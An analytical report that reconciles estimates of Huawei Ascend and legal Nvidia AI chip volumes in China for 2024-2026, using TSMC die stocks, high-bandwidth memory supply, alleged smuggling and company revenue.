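The highest estimate of chips made is 15% above the lowest, but for computing capacity the gap is about 50%, almost entirely because the estimates split the total differently between the two models. Uncertainty about the number of 910Cs therefore matters more than uncertainty about the total when estimating how much computing capacity Huawei added in 2025.

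The sources seem to disagree about how many chips Huawei made, rather than just using different units again. SemiAnalysis probably counted packages, not dies, even though half of its 653,000 is about 327,000, close to what Bloomberg and Bernstein have. The same article says that 13 million stacks of memory are enough for 1.6 million 910C packages, or about eight stacks for each, so its 910C is the whole package.

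Epoch AI favoured SemiAnalysis's estimate because SemiAnalysis specialises in semiconductors and published far more detail, whereas the other estimates reached the public only as numbers in news stories. That is a fair reason, but it means that Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 relies on SemiAnalysis. So does ChinaTalk's count of 650,000 910Cs, which comes from Epoch AI. Their agreement with SemiAnalysis on a large number of 910Cs is therefore not independent evidence.

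### Chips made, chips sold and chips that could have been made

Kessler spoke of capacity, IDC counts shipments, and Patel and colleagues give Huawei's "production" as a number of units "shipped". These measures may not be close, because Huawei's business was not steady in these years and Huawei is also one of its own customers. Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei had told customers it was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, and that it was reserving about 100,000 more for its own cloud division and possibly for some state-linked projects. On those figures, a count of sales to outside customers would miss about a third of the 910Cs.

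Cambricon, which made more chips than it sold in 2025, had done the opposite a year earlier. Epoch AI worked backwards from the growth rates in the company's 2025 report and found that in 2024 it sold about 38,900 chips of all kinds but made only about 25,000. (Epoch AI attributes the gap in 2024 to small embedded chips that sell for very little, so the accelerators themselves may have been closer to balance.)

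Capacity is an even looser measure. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei would be able to make "millions of chips" in 2025, but they count only 805,000 because they thought Huawei lacked the memory to finish more. One passage implies that it could have finished nearly 1.5 million with enough memory, but another gives 1,175,000. The 805,000 count depends on neither, but this inconsistency is a reason not to rely on their estimates of potential output.

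### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei's Ascend output also differs from Chinese output because many of the logic dies inside the chips came from Taiwan. US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC-made die. Press reports that month identified Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, as the customer that had ordered such dies. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and in January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Sophgo to its list of companies that American suppliers may not serve without a licence.

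Lennart Heim, an analyst who studies AI computing and policy, estimated the number of TSMC dies at about 3 million, enough for 1.4 to 1.5 million 910Cs, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. His die estimate is close to the 2.9 million that Patel and colleagues counted. The 910C teardown that Epoch AI cites also found TSMC dies, but teardowns cover only the few chips that analysts manage to buy, so they cannot show what share of all Ascends contained them.

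Patel and colleagues call these dies a "die bank", and its size matters a great deal for anyone trying to judge Chinese factories. Across 2024 and 2025 Epoch AI counts 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which together contain

600,000 × 1 + 650,000 × 2 = 1,900,000 dies

If 80% of packages survive assembly, Huawei would have needed about 2.4 million dies to make its 2024 and 2025 Ascend chips. Its stock of TSMC dies was about half a million larger than that, so in principle it could have built every chip from them, provided the dies worked. Huawei did not do so, since SMIC was also making Ascend dies, but the number of finished chips alone doesn't show how many dies SMIC contributed. SMIC's share could be anywhere from almost none to almost all.

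The stock of dies inflates estimates of SMIC's output, but it also makes estimates of Huawei's output too low if they are based on SMIC's wafers and yields, because SMIC did not make all the dies Huawei used. Huawei obtained the stock in 2024 and was still packaging it in 2025, so its 2025 output partly reflects an earlier purchase that it cannot easily repeat. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out within nine months of September 2025. Extending a straight line through 2024 and 2025 would therefore treat a one-off supply as growth in Chinese manufacturing.

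### What the 200,000 could have meant

If Kessler meant all Ascend chips, his figure was too low by a factor of about four. Epoch AI suggests he may have meant only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Taken strictly, this reading is hard to accept, because such chips need Chinese HBM, and Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, had not shipped much of it. A strict count for 2025 would probably have been close to zero.

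He may instead have meant chips with logic dies from SMIC and memory from anywhere. That would be a sensible figure for an export-control official to assess, and shipment figures can't refute this reading because some of the shipped chips could have used dies from the TSMC stock. But his quoted words don't limit the figure to such chips, and "Huawei Ascend chip production capacity" would be a strange way to describe it.

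A third possibility is that the number referred to something narrower, such as 910Cs for outside customers, for which Bloomberg's sources later gave a figure of exactly 200,000. The match may well be a coincidence, because 200,000 is also the Financial Times's figure for 910Bs in 2024 and Epoch AI's for 910Bs in 2025. Timing could also explain some of the gap. Kessler was forecasting in June, and Bloomberg reported that Huawei had struggled to deliver 910Cs for much of the year and then improved its output over the summer. But that improvement is very unlikely to have quadrupled production for the full year.

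### How each side used the numbers

Kessler's figure suited his agency. BIS writes and enforces the controls, and a low number for Huawei suggested that they were working. The press took it that way, as in Bloomberg Law's headline *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). But Kessler was also at the hearing to ask for money, and he warned against "a false sense of security" and said that China was catching up quickly. UDN's Taiwanese account of the hearing, *美商務部談出口管制 限縮華為AI晶片產量*, says he wanted the enforcement budget doubled, with 200 more agents in the United States and more than 30 export control officers abroad instead of 12. It also cites TechInsights' estimate that Chinese demand for AI accelerators was about 1.5 million in 2024, of which 200,000 Ascends would have met only a small part.

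Nvidia, by contrast, has an interest in high counts of Ascends, because if Huawei can supply the Chinese market, a ban on American chips costs Nvidia sales without depriving China of much. In May 2025 Jensen Huang called the export controls a failure and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop faster. The IDC figures reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* also help Nvidia's case. IDC counted about 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, of which Chinese vendors supplied 1.65 million (41%) and Nvidia about 2.2 million (55%). However, these are shares of cards, which are a poor measure of shares of computing capacity.

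But people who give high counts don't necessarily oppose the controls. Patel and colleagues dismissed Kessler's 200,000 as "significantly off the mark" but strongly supported tighter enforcement. They argued that Huawei had reached 805,000 only with foreign dies and foreign memory, and that once those ran out its output would fall in 2026 unless smugglers brought in more memory. They therefore rejected the claim that Nvidia had to be allowed to sell its Blackwell chips in China because Huawei was catching up. SemiAnalysis has its own stake in the question. It sells research on the chip industry, and it had told the US government about a scheme for getting memory into China before exposing the scheme publicly, so it has some reason to see enforcement as what matters. Readers can judge its count for 2025 separately from its forecast for 2026.

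Michael Deng, a Bloomberg economist quoted by Gulf News, thought Huawei's plan to double output showed real progress in working around export controls. He also thought it showed the controls' effect, since Huawei was stuck at 7 nm and relied on stockpiled foreign memory. The people who gave Bloomberg the plan may have had their own motives. Huawei was trying to win customers from Nvidia that autumn but could not deliver enough chips, so it had an obvious reason to let buyers know that more were coming. But the same people described yields as underwhelming and spoke of a persistent shortage, which does not sound like a sales pitch.

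By 2026 members of Congress were citing the number of TSMC dies, often incorrectly. At a House hearing in July, Representative Young Kim cited TechInsights as saying that Huawei had used shell companies in 2024 to obtain about 3 million AI chips made by TSMC, according to UDN's *美商務部次長：為中國空殼公司生產晶片違反規定*. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Kessler that month, and warns in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) that Huawei could "once again divert millions of advanced AI chips to China."

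Both were almost certainly talking about dies. If Huawei had put all 2.9 million into 910Cs, it would have made at most 1.45 million chips. If it first made the 600,000 910Bs that Epoch AI counts, the remaining dies would have been enough for 1.15 million 910Cs, for a total of 1.75 million chips. "3 million chips" would be right only if every die had gone into a 910B, and no estimator thinks Huawei made close to that many.

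The slip makes the breach sound up to twice as large as it was, but the breach was still very large. Representative Bill Huizenga called it "the worst violation of export controls in American history" and complained that TSMC had not yet been penalized (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*). Members of Congress also disagreed with Kessler about whether it could happen again. Kessler told Kim that the rules already forbid chipmakers to supply Chinese front companies and contain no loophole. Warren argues in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that BIS left a loophole in its rule on the checks chip factories must make on their customers.

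### Which figures the later evidence favours

For 2025, the later evidence suggests about 800,000 chips. IDC's figure of 812,000 is within 1% of the SemiAnalysis forecast, and IDC published it after the year ended. IDC's figure for Cambricon, 116,000 cards, is also close to that company's reported sales, of which Epoch AI estimates about 110,000 were accelerators. This is only partial support for IDC's accuracy on Huawei, because IDC could have taken the Cambricon number from Cambricon's annual report. Huawei publishes no such number, so IDC had to estimate it or ask the company.

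The main dissent among later estimates comes from the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES. According to DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy*, Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, an increase of 136%. That implies

2,123,000 ÷ 2.36 ≈ 900,000

for all Chinese vendors in 2025, against IDC's 1.65 million. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to take more than half of the 2026 total. If its share was similar in 2025, Huawei shipped perhaps 450,000 to 550,000 chips. Some of the gap must come from the word "high-end", which presumably excludes many of the weaker cards that IDC counts, and could exclude some 910Bs. I​f it does not, then DIGITIMES and IDC disagree about Huawei by several hundred thousand chips. Bloomberg's sources, Mizuho and Bernstein all point to around 700,000, so a figure near 500,000 looks too low, but not impossible.

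There is less evidence for 2024, and none of it is as good as the IDC report. Three of the four estimates for the 910B are between 400,000 and 450,000, while the Financial Times estimate is 200,000. Only SemiAnalysis has estimated the number of early 910Cs, at roughly 50,000. Adding these to the three higher 910B estimates gives a total of 450,000 to 500,000 chips.

It is still unclear how many of Huawei's 2025 chips were 910Cs, because the published IDC figures do not divide the total by model. If 300,000 of IDC's 812,000 chips were 910Cs, Huawei would have used about 1.11 million dies, slightly more than the 1 million that Bloomberg's sources gave as the maximum. If 653,000 were, it would have used 1.46 million. The 300,000 figure is closer to what Huawei's planners reportedly expected, while the 653,000 figure comes from the more detailed published work. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Huawei's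 2025 output, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, includes the output implied by 653,000 910Cs but not by 300,000. Bernstein's even split would give about 385,000 H100e, well below the interval's lower end.

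## High-bandwidth memory as a ceiling on Chinese output in 2026

Analysts could check their estimates of Huawei's 2025 output against a market-research count published after the year ended. No such count exists yet for 2026, so they have forecast output from the supply of parts, especially high-bandwidth memory. The United States has restricted foreign sales of this memory to China since December 2024, and Chinese manufacturers have barely begun to make it. The forecasts still range from about 250,000 Ascend chips to 1.5 million.

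### Dies or memory, whichever runs out first

A finished chip needs both logic dies and memory, so the scarcer of the two sets the limit:

finished chips = the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (stacks ÷ stacks per chip), × assembly yield

A 910C takes eight 16-gigabyte (GB) stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a 910B, which has half as many logic dies, takes four. Because both models need four stacks per die, switching to 910Bs when memory is short lets Huawei make more packages but doesn't increase the number of dies it can use.

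Patel and colleagues applied this rule in September 2025. They calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if all of China's advanced logic capacity went to Ascend and every die could be paired with memory. But they forecast only 250,000 to 300,000, because Chinese-made memory would not be enough for more.

The die side of the comparison can be checked roughly. The largest detailed forecast for 2026, from Epoch AI, includes 430,000 910Cs and about 1.07 million chips of the newer Ascend 950 series, which have two smaller dies each. At an assembly yield of 80%, Huawei would need about 1.1 million working dies for the 910Cs and 2.7 million for the 950s. Epoch AI's illustrative defect density gives yields of 18% and 35%, and a wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller:

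1,075,000 ÷ 18% ÷ 80 ≈ 75,000 wafers for the 910Cs

2,675,000 ÷ 35% ÷ 143 ≈ 53,000 wafers for the 950s

That is about 10,700 wafers a month, against the capacity of 60,000 that Patel and colleagues conservatively expected SMIC to have in 2026. If both yields were half as good, SMIC would still need little more than a third of its capacity. The calculation ignores any TSMC dies that Huawei has left, which would reduce the number of wafers needed.

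People who spoke to Reuters in October 2026 about Chinese AI chipmakers blamed the shortage on memory, and the wafer arithmetic supports them unless SMIC's yields are much worse than anyone has suggested. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* points to SMIC's difficulty in raising 7 nm output. It reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company did not have enough capacity to satisfy demand even in China, but he didn't say what kind of capacity.

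### What was left of the foreign stockpile

Chinese companies bought most of their foreign HBM just before the December 2024 controls took full effect, after months of press reports that they were coming. Patel and colleagues count 11.4 million stacks that Samsung supplied directly to China, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and full compliance. Samsung had failed to enter the supply chain for Western AI chips, so it was selling to Chinese customers, who passed the memory on to Huawei. Other suppliers and routes bring the total to 13 million.

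The same research firm had already published that total in the spring, in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). The paper put it at enough memory for 1.6 million 910Cs, which assumes no losses in assembly. At an 80% yield, the same memory would be enough for 1.3 million.

Epoch AI worked out how much of this memory Huawei still had at the start of 2026. It assumed that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, and that from late 2024 to the end of 2025 the company made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs:

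13,000,000 × 80% = 10,400,000 stacks for Huawei

300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8 = 6,080,000 stacks in finished chips

6,080,000 ÷ 80% = 7,600,000 stacks used, including those lost in assembly

10,400,000 − 7,600,000 = 2,800,000 stacks left

2,800,000 ÷ 8 × 80% = 280,000 more 910Cs

The estimate is the small difference between two large and uncertain numbers, so modest changes to the inputs change it a lot. Each row below changes one assumption and holds the others fixed.

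| Assumption changed | Stacks left | 910Cs they allow |
|---|---|---|
| None (Epoch AI) | 2.8 million | 280,000 |
| Huawei got 70% of the stacks | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| Huawei got 90% | 4.1 million | 410,000 |
| Huawei got all of them | 5.4 million | 540,000 |
| Only Samsung's 11.4 million stacks existed | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| Huawei made fewer 910Cs in 2025, as Bloomberg reported | 4.8 million | 480,000 |
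| The 13 million also supplied all of 2024's Ascends | 0.9 million | 90,000 |

The 80% share is an assumption with little evidence to test it. The spring article credited Huawei with all 13 million stacks, while the September one credited them to China as a whole. Huawei shipped only about half of the Chinese-made accelerator cards that IDC counted in 2025, which might suggest a lower share, but many of the other vendors' cards are weaker and probably carry less memory. The 11.4 million row is a low case that includes only the stacks that came directly from Samsung and assumes the other 1.6 million of the 13 million never arrived.

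The Bloomberg row uses the lower 910C count for 2025, about 300,000, together with up to 400,000 910Bs. Those chips would have used about 2 million fewer memory stacks than Epoch AI assumes, and Huawei would have carried the unused stacks into 2026. If the low count for 2025 is right, output in 2026 should therefore be higher, unless Huawei had less memory to begin with.

The last row concerns timing. Epoch AI treats the 13 million stacks as what China held when the controls took effect, so it subtracts only the memory in chips that Huawei made from then on. But if 13 million is everything China bought over a longer period, some of it had already gone into the 910Bs of early 2024. That would explain why Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. The Ascends they count for 2024 and 2025 would need about 10.1 million stacks at an 80% assembly yield, nearly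 all of Huawei's 10.4 million.

### Smuggled memory, inferred from revenue

The December 2024 ban covered HBM sold as a separate part, but a chip that already contained HBM could still go to China if its computing speed was below the limits. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues alleged that two companies were exploiting this. By their account, CoAsia Electronics, the sole distributor of Samsung's HBM in Greater China, sold the memory to Faraday, which designs chips for other companies. Faraday had a packaging company mount it beside a cheap logic die and shipped the result to China, where buyers melted the solder and removed the memory. Patel and colleagues suggested that Faraday deliberately used weak, low-temperature solder to make this easier, and they called the shipments "technically allowed".

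The main public evidence was CoAsia's revenue, which rose sharply in 2025, just after the controls took effect. By September the same firm thought the trade had stopped, because it had exposed the scheme and the companies' revenue had returned to normal, but it warned that smugglers could have other sources. Epoch AI describes the two companies as "allegedly" smuggling and quotes neither of them. Samsung and SK Hynix said they had stopped doing business with Huawei after the restrictions, according to SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum, but that does not rule out sales through distributors.

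Both distributors publish their revenue every month, and Epoch AI turned the increase into an amount of memory:

smuggled GB = (revenue − normal revenue) ÷ $15 per GB

Epoch AI assigned Huawei 80% of the estimated smuggled memory. For 2025, that is enough for about 150,000 910Cs. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used this memory in that year's chips and saved the same amount of its stockpile for 2026, which raises the number of chips the stockpile could supply in 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000. For 2026, it estimates enough smuggled memory for another 80,000 chips, in this case Ascend 950DTs. If Epoch AI also applied its usual 80% assembly yield, the two estimates correspond to unexplained revenue of roughly $450 million in 2025 and $180 million in 2026.

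The estimate depends heavily on the assumed price per GB. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cites people familiar with the trade who say that memory from unofficial channels can cost several times more than usual. If CoAsia and Faraday had charged $45 per GB, their extra revenue in 2025 would have covered the memory for only 50,000 910Cs. Epoch AI calls $15 "very conservative" when it prices a hypothetical surge of smuggled memory in 2028, where a low price keeps the estimated bill small. Dividing revenue by price to estimate the amount of memory has the opposite effect, since a low price makes the smuggling look larger. But dealers further down the chain may take most of the markup, in which case it would not appear in the two companies' filings and $15 might be about right.

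CoAsia's normal revenue is also hard to estimate because memory prices rose so much in this period. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, report that the average price of one Chinese maker's ordinary memory rose 63% in the third quarter of 2025, 68% in the fourth and 57% in the first quarter of 2026, more than quadrupling in total. If CoAsia sells ordinary Samsung memory as well as HBM, its revenue would have risen even without smuggling. This affects the 2026 figure more than the jump in early 2025, which came before the price rises.

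The type of memory raises another doubt about 2026. The scheme that Patel and colleagues described involved HBM2E, an older generation. The 950DT needs HBM3 or better, so Epoch AI has to assume that the smuggled memory was newer. If it was not, Huawei could not have used it for those 80,000 chips, though it might have made more 910Cs. The method can also undercount smuggled memory, since private companies do not file monthly revenue. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and says to treat it as "a scenario rather than a point estimate". About 230,000 of its 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 depend on this estimate.

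### What Chinese memory makers can add

CXMT mainly makes DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. HBM is built from stacked DRAM dies, so CXMT can convert some of its production to HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. They checked this against its filings for a stock-market listing, in which ordinary memory accounts for roughly 99% of 2025 revenue. They expect CXMT to use nearly 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026 and 55,000 a year later. Ordinary memory currently earns higher margins than HBM, so CXMT has little commercial reason to switch. Their forecast assumes that the government will push it to do so.

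Epoch AI treats the forecast of 30,000 wafers a month as the rate CXMT reaches in December 2026. It also assumes a five-month lag from memory wafer to finished chip, so only wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026 count toward 2026 output. If monthly production climbs steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers, that is at most 110,000 wafers, compared with 360,000 for a full year at the final rate. Epoch AI says the two adjustments together cut its estimate of Huawei's output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

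Epoch AI then assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM, because Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers also want it. It adds a smaller company, XMC, which it assumes makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Together, this is enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in the 96 GB version.

This is close to Patel and colleagues' forecast a year earlier that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks, or 32 million GB, in 2026. Working back from Epoch AI's 240,000 chips, again at an 80% assembly yield, gives about 34 million GB from CXMT. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI took its wafer figures from the same research firm.

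Reports from late 2026 suggest that both forecasts were too high. In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* said CXMT had begun making HBM3E, a newer generation, in small quantities. In late October, Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. The two accounts are compatible if the small quantities were samples. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader, and one of Reuters' sources said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation in tests. With a five-month lag, memory from the limited production would go into chips finished in 2027.

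CXMT could have supplied the 950DT with the older HBM3 instead, and it has sent Huawei samples. But Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) concludes that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume, and notes that CXMT's prospectus lists no HBM project. XMC has been building a line for 3,000 HBM wafers a month since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed that the line is producing. In July 2024 the South China Morning Post cited sources who said Huawei was developing HBM with XMC, but Huawei dismissed this as a "rumour".

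The estimate of 240,000 Huawei chips using Chinese-made HBM is probably the weakest of the larger items in Epoch AI's forecast after the smuggling estimate. If Chinese makers delivered just a quarter of that memory, Huawei's total of 1.5 million would fall by only 180,000 chips, or 12%, because most of the chips don't use Chinese HBM.

### Why the forecasts differ

The next table compares the forecasts. For the first three rows, the H100e column uses Epoch AI's conversion for 2026, about 0.79 H100e for a 910C and 0.5 for any chip in the 950 series.

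| Forecast for 2026 | Ascends | Which models | H100e | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | 910C | about 200,000–240,000 | Chinese HBM only |
| Bloomberg's sources, in Gulf News, September 2025 | about 600,000 | 910C only | about 470,000 | not stated |
| Epoch AI, chips with HBM | 750,000 | 910C and 950DT | about 500,000 | Chinese, stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
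| Epoch AI, all chips | 1,500,000 | the above and 950PR | 880,000 | the above and other memory |
| Wall Street Journal, in Epoch AI | 1,500,000 | all Ascends | – | not stated |

Patel and colleagues' lowest forecast assumes that the foreign memory stockpile is gone and smuggling has stopped. Epoch AI's figure for chips with only Chinese HBM, 240,000, is almost the same. Its other 510,000 HBM chips depend on foreign memory that Patel and colleagues either expected Huawei to have used up by then or deliberately left out.

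Huawei's plan, reported by Bloomberg and republished by Gulf News, falls between them. Huawei would need 6 million stacks to finish 600,000 910Cs. The leftover stockpile estimated by Epoch AI would provide 2.8 million, memory smuggled in 2025 another 1.5 million, and a 75% share of CXMT's 2 million stacks a further 1.5 million. That makes 5.8 million, enough for 580,000 chips, so Huawei's planners may have been counting on roughly the same supplies. If so, they expected the foreign memory to last longer than Patel and colleagues did.

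Most of the remaining gap comes from a single product. Epoch AI assigns 750,000 of its 1.5 million chips to the Ascend 950PR, the prefill version of the 950. It thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, instead of HBM. CXMT makes LPDDR in large quantities. Epoch AI notes that the 950PR went into volume production early in 2026, when CXMT's HBM output was far too small for hundreds of thousands of chips. It also cites the chip's memory bandwidth, which is half that of the 910C despite equal capacity, and a purported photograph that shows the memory too far from the compute dies for HBM.

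Huawei, however, classes the memory as HBM. It said in 2025 that it would offer two kinds of its own design, and it lists the memory in the 950PR as one of them, HiBL 1.0. Tom's Hardware accordingly says that the Atlas 350, a card built on the 950PR, carries 112 GB of HBM. Huawei hasn't said who makes the memory.

The supply forecasts support Epoch AI's reading. If 750,000 chips each carried 112 GB of true HBM, Huawei would need 105 million GB, allowing for assembly losses. That is about three times CXMT's output for the whole year in either forecast. Huawei may be using "HBM" as a brand name for something simpler, or CXMT may have designed a custom memory that falls between the two types, which Epoch AI also considers possible. Otherwise, Huawei either has a large source of HBM that nobody has identified or will ship far fewer 950PRs than it planned.

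Patel and colleagues rejected slower memory because they thought it unsuitable for leading language models that use modern reinforcement learning and for serving models on a large scale. They were right about the drawback. The 750,000 950PRs have a combined memory bandwidth of 1.2 million terabytes per second, slightly less than the 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's forecast. But Huawei can put the cheaper memory in chips for prefill and save its HBM for decode. Patel and colleagues were therefore probably wrong to forecast that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025, but their view that HBM would hold Huawei back has proved more accurate. Without the 950PR, even Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 comes to about 500,000 H100e, slightly below the 2025 total from its own chip counts.

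The match between Epoch AI's and the Wall Street Journal's figures is weaker support than it seems, because both may partly reflect the same Huawei plan. The Journal reported what Huawei expects to ship. Half of Epoch AI's total, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a press report of what Huawei plans to ship, not from an estimate based on memory supply.

### What Huawei has shipped so far

The closest thing to an official count is Huawei's statement in September 2026 that customers had deployed over 1,000 910C "super-nodes", according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). A super-node links many chips into one system. Huawei's standard super-node for the 910C, the CloudMatrix 384, has 384 chips, so if all the super-nodes were this size, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. Huawei gave no start date, and the figure leaves out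 910Cs in smaller systems, so it can't be used to separate 2025 output from 2026 output. The total is slightly higher than the sum of Bloomberg's figure for 2025 and the early chips of 2024, which is about 350,000. Either Huawei kept making 910Cs in 2026, as Epoch AI assumes, or it made more in 2025 than Bloomberg's sources said.

Huawei's revenue gives another rough check. In May 2026 Arámburo (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to reach about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and that most of the orders were for the 950PR. Dividing the 2025 revenue by 800,000 chips gives an average of about $9,400. At that price $12 billion would pay for 1.28 million chips:

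$12,000,000,000 ÷ $9,400 ≈ 1,280,000

However, Reuters reports that Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory became more expensive. If the average price rose 20%, the same revenue would cover about 1.06 million chips, and if it rose 50%, about 850,000. For $12 billion to cover 1.5 million chips, the average price would have to fall to $8,000.

That could happen if the 950PR, with its cheaper memory, sells for much less than a 910C. The forecast also covered only orders Huawei had received by the spring, before the 950DT was due and before some of the price rises, and it excludes chips Huawei keeps for its own cloud. Revenue is therefore a rough guide, but it fits a total of around 1 million to 1.3 million Ascends at least as well as 1.5 million, and is very hard to reconcile with 300,000.

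## Legal Nvidia sales to China, from company filings to the H200s held in Hong Kong

Dividing revenue by an average price gives only a rough check on estimates for Huawei, because its AI chip revenue was reported second-hand and its prices are poorly known. The method works much better for Nvidia, which reports its revenue every quarter and whose prices journalists and analysts have followed for years. Also, from late 2022 to April 2025, the chips Nvidia could legally sell to Chinese customers were mostly models it made only for them. ChinaTalk is more confident in its count of legal foreign chips than in any other part of its total.

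### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre division, which Nvidia splits into networking and "compute". Compute revenue comes almost entirely from chips and servers, with perhaps 1% to 5% from software and cloud services. It was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025.

The next step is to divide that money among chip models. Nvidia doesn't publish a consistent breakdown, so Epoch AI pieces one together from what executives tell investors each quarter. For the H20 it uses a share of about 13%, because that was China's share of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. Press reports put the H20 at $12,000 to $15,000 in 2024. Epoch AI uses a range of $10,000 to $15,000 for that year, with a middle value of $12,200, and $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025, with a middle value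 of $11,400.

For the fiscal year to January 2025, the sum is roughly:

$102,300,000,000 × 13% ÷ $12,200 ≈ 1,090,000 H20s

The following quarter, which ended in April 2025, needs no assumption about the share, because Nvidia (2025) published its H20 sales of $4.6 billion:

$4,600,000,000 ÷ $11,400 ≈ 404,000 H20s

Together these make about 1,494,000 chips, almost exactly ChinaTalk's count of 1,495,352. The match is partly luck because the inputs are so rounded, but it shows that the count depends mainly on Nvidia's revenue, one assumed share and two prices. The total would be 1.24 million if every chip had sold at the top of its price range and 1.79 million if every chip had sold at the bottom.

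The 13% share is a reasonable guess, since the H20 made up about 13% of compute revenue in the quarter for which Nvidia published the figure. H20 revenue also can't exceed Nvidia's total revenue from China and Hong Kong, which was $17.11 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, according to Shilov in *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x*. The assumed $13.3 billion for the H20 leaves $3.8 billion for gaming cards, networking and everything else. If those other products brought in $5 billion, the estimated H20 count would fall by about 100,000 chips. The $17.11 billion excludes products that Nvidia bills to companies in Singapore, and some of those products may also have ended up in China.

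Nvidia also sells some of its chips already built into servers, so part of its compute revenue pays for other components. Dividing all of that revenue by the price of a bare chip overestimates the number of chips sold. Epoch AI deals with this by widening its price ranges instead of estimating the server share.

Huang's late-2025 slide allows a partial test of Epoch AI's model. The slide listed sales outside China of 4 million chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and 3 million from the Blackwell generation. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high and 15% too low, which are small errors for this subject. Because the slide excluded China, it tests the method but not the Chinese counts. Those counts do not require dividing revenue between two generations on sale at once, as the worldwide counts do, but they depend just as much on the assumed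 prices.

Other published figures for 2024 are also close to a million. Reuters reported analysts' estimates of about 1 million H20s, worth more than $12 billion. An earlier Epoch AI article put legal deliveries of all Nvidia GPUs to China at roughly the same number. Anyone estimating H20 sales starts from the same filings and similar prices, so the agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it appears.

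### The series for China

The table gives ChinaTalk's count for each model.

| Chip | Main period of sale to China | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 197,789 | 62,363 |
| AMD MI250X | before October 2022 | about 3,000 | 582 |
| Nvidia A800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,077 | 38,175 |
| Nvidia H800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,423 | 116,423 |
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |
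| AMD MI308X | to April 2025 | 32,500 | 21,523 |
| Total | | about 1,966,000 | about 463,000 |

ChinaTalk rounds the total to "over 460,000" H100e and gives a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. H20s make up three-quarters of the chips but slightly less than half of the computing capacity, while H800s make up 6% of the chips and a quarter of the capacity. Miscounting one H800 therefore changes the capacity estimate about seven times as much as miscounting one H20.

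The A100 figure is the weakest. Nvidia sold the same A100 worldwide, so an estimator has to guess China's share of sales, whereas Nvidia designed the H20 for China and sold nearly all of them there. The figure may also leave out the earliest purchases. ChinaTalk describes it as covering the two years before the October 2022 controls, but Epoch AI's Nvidia data begin in 2022. At about $12,200 each, 197,789 A100s would have cost $2.4 billion, or 21% of Nvidia's compute revenue for the fiscal year that began in February 2022. That is a believable share for China in that year alone, which suggests that the count includes few chips from 2020 and 2021. Even so, doubling the A100 count would raise the total only to about 525,000 H100e, still within ChinaTalk's interval.

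ChinaTalk attributes most of the interval's width to uncertainty about the A100. That can't explain all of it, because the lower end is about 68,000 H100e below the total, which is more than all the A100s combined. The H20's price range alone moves the total by about 40,000 H100e in either direction.

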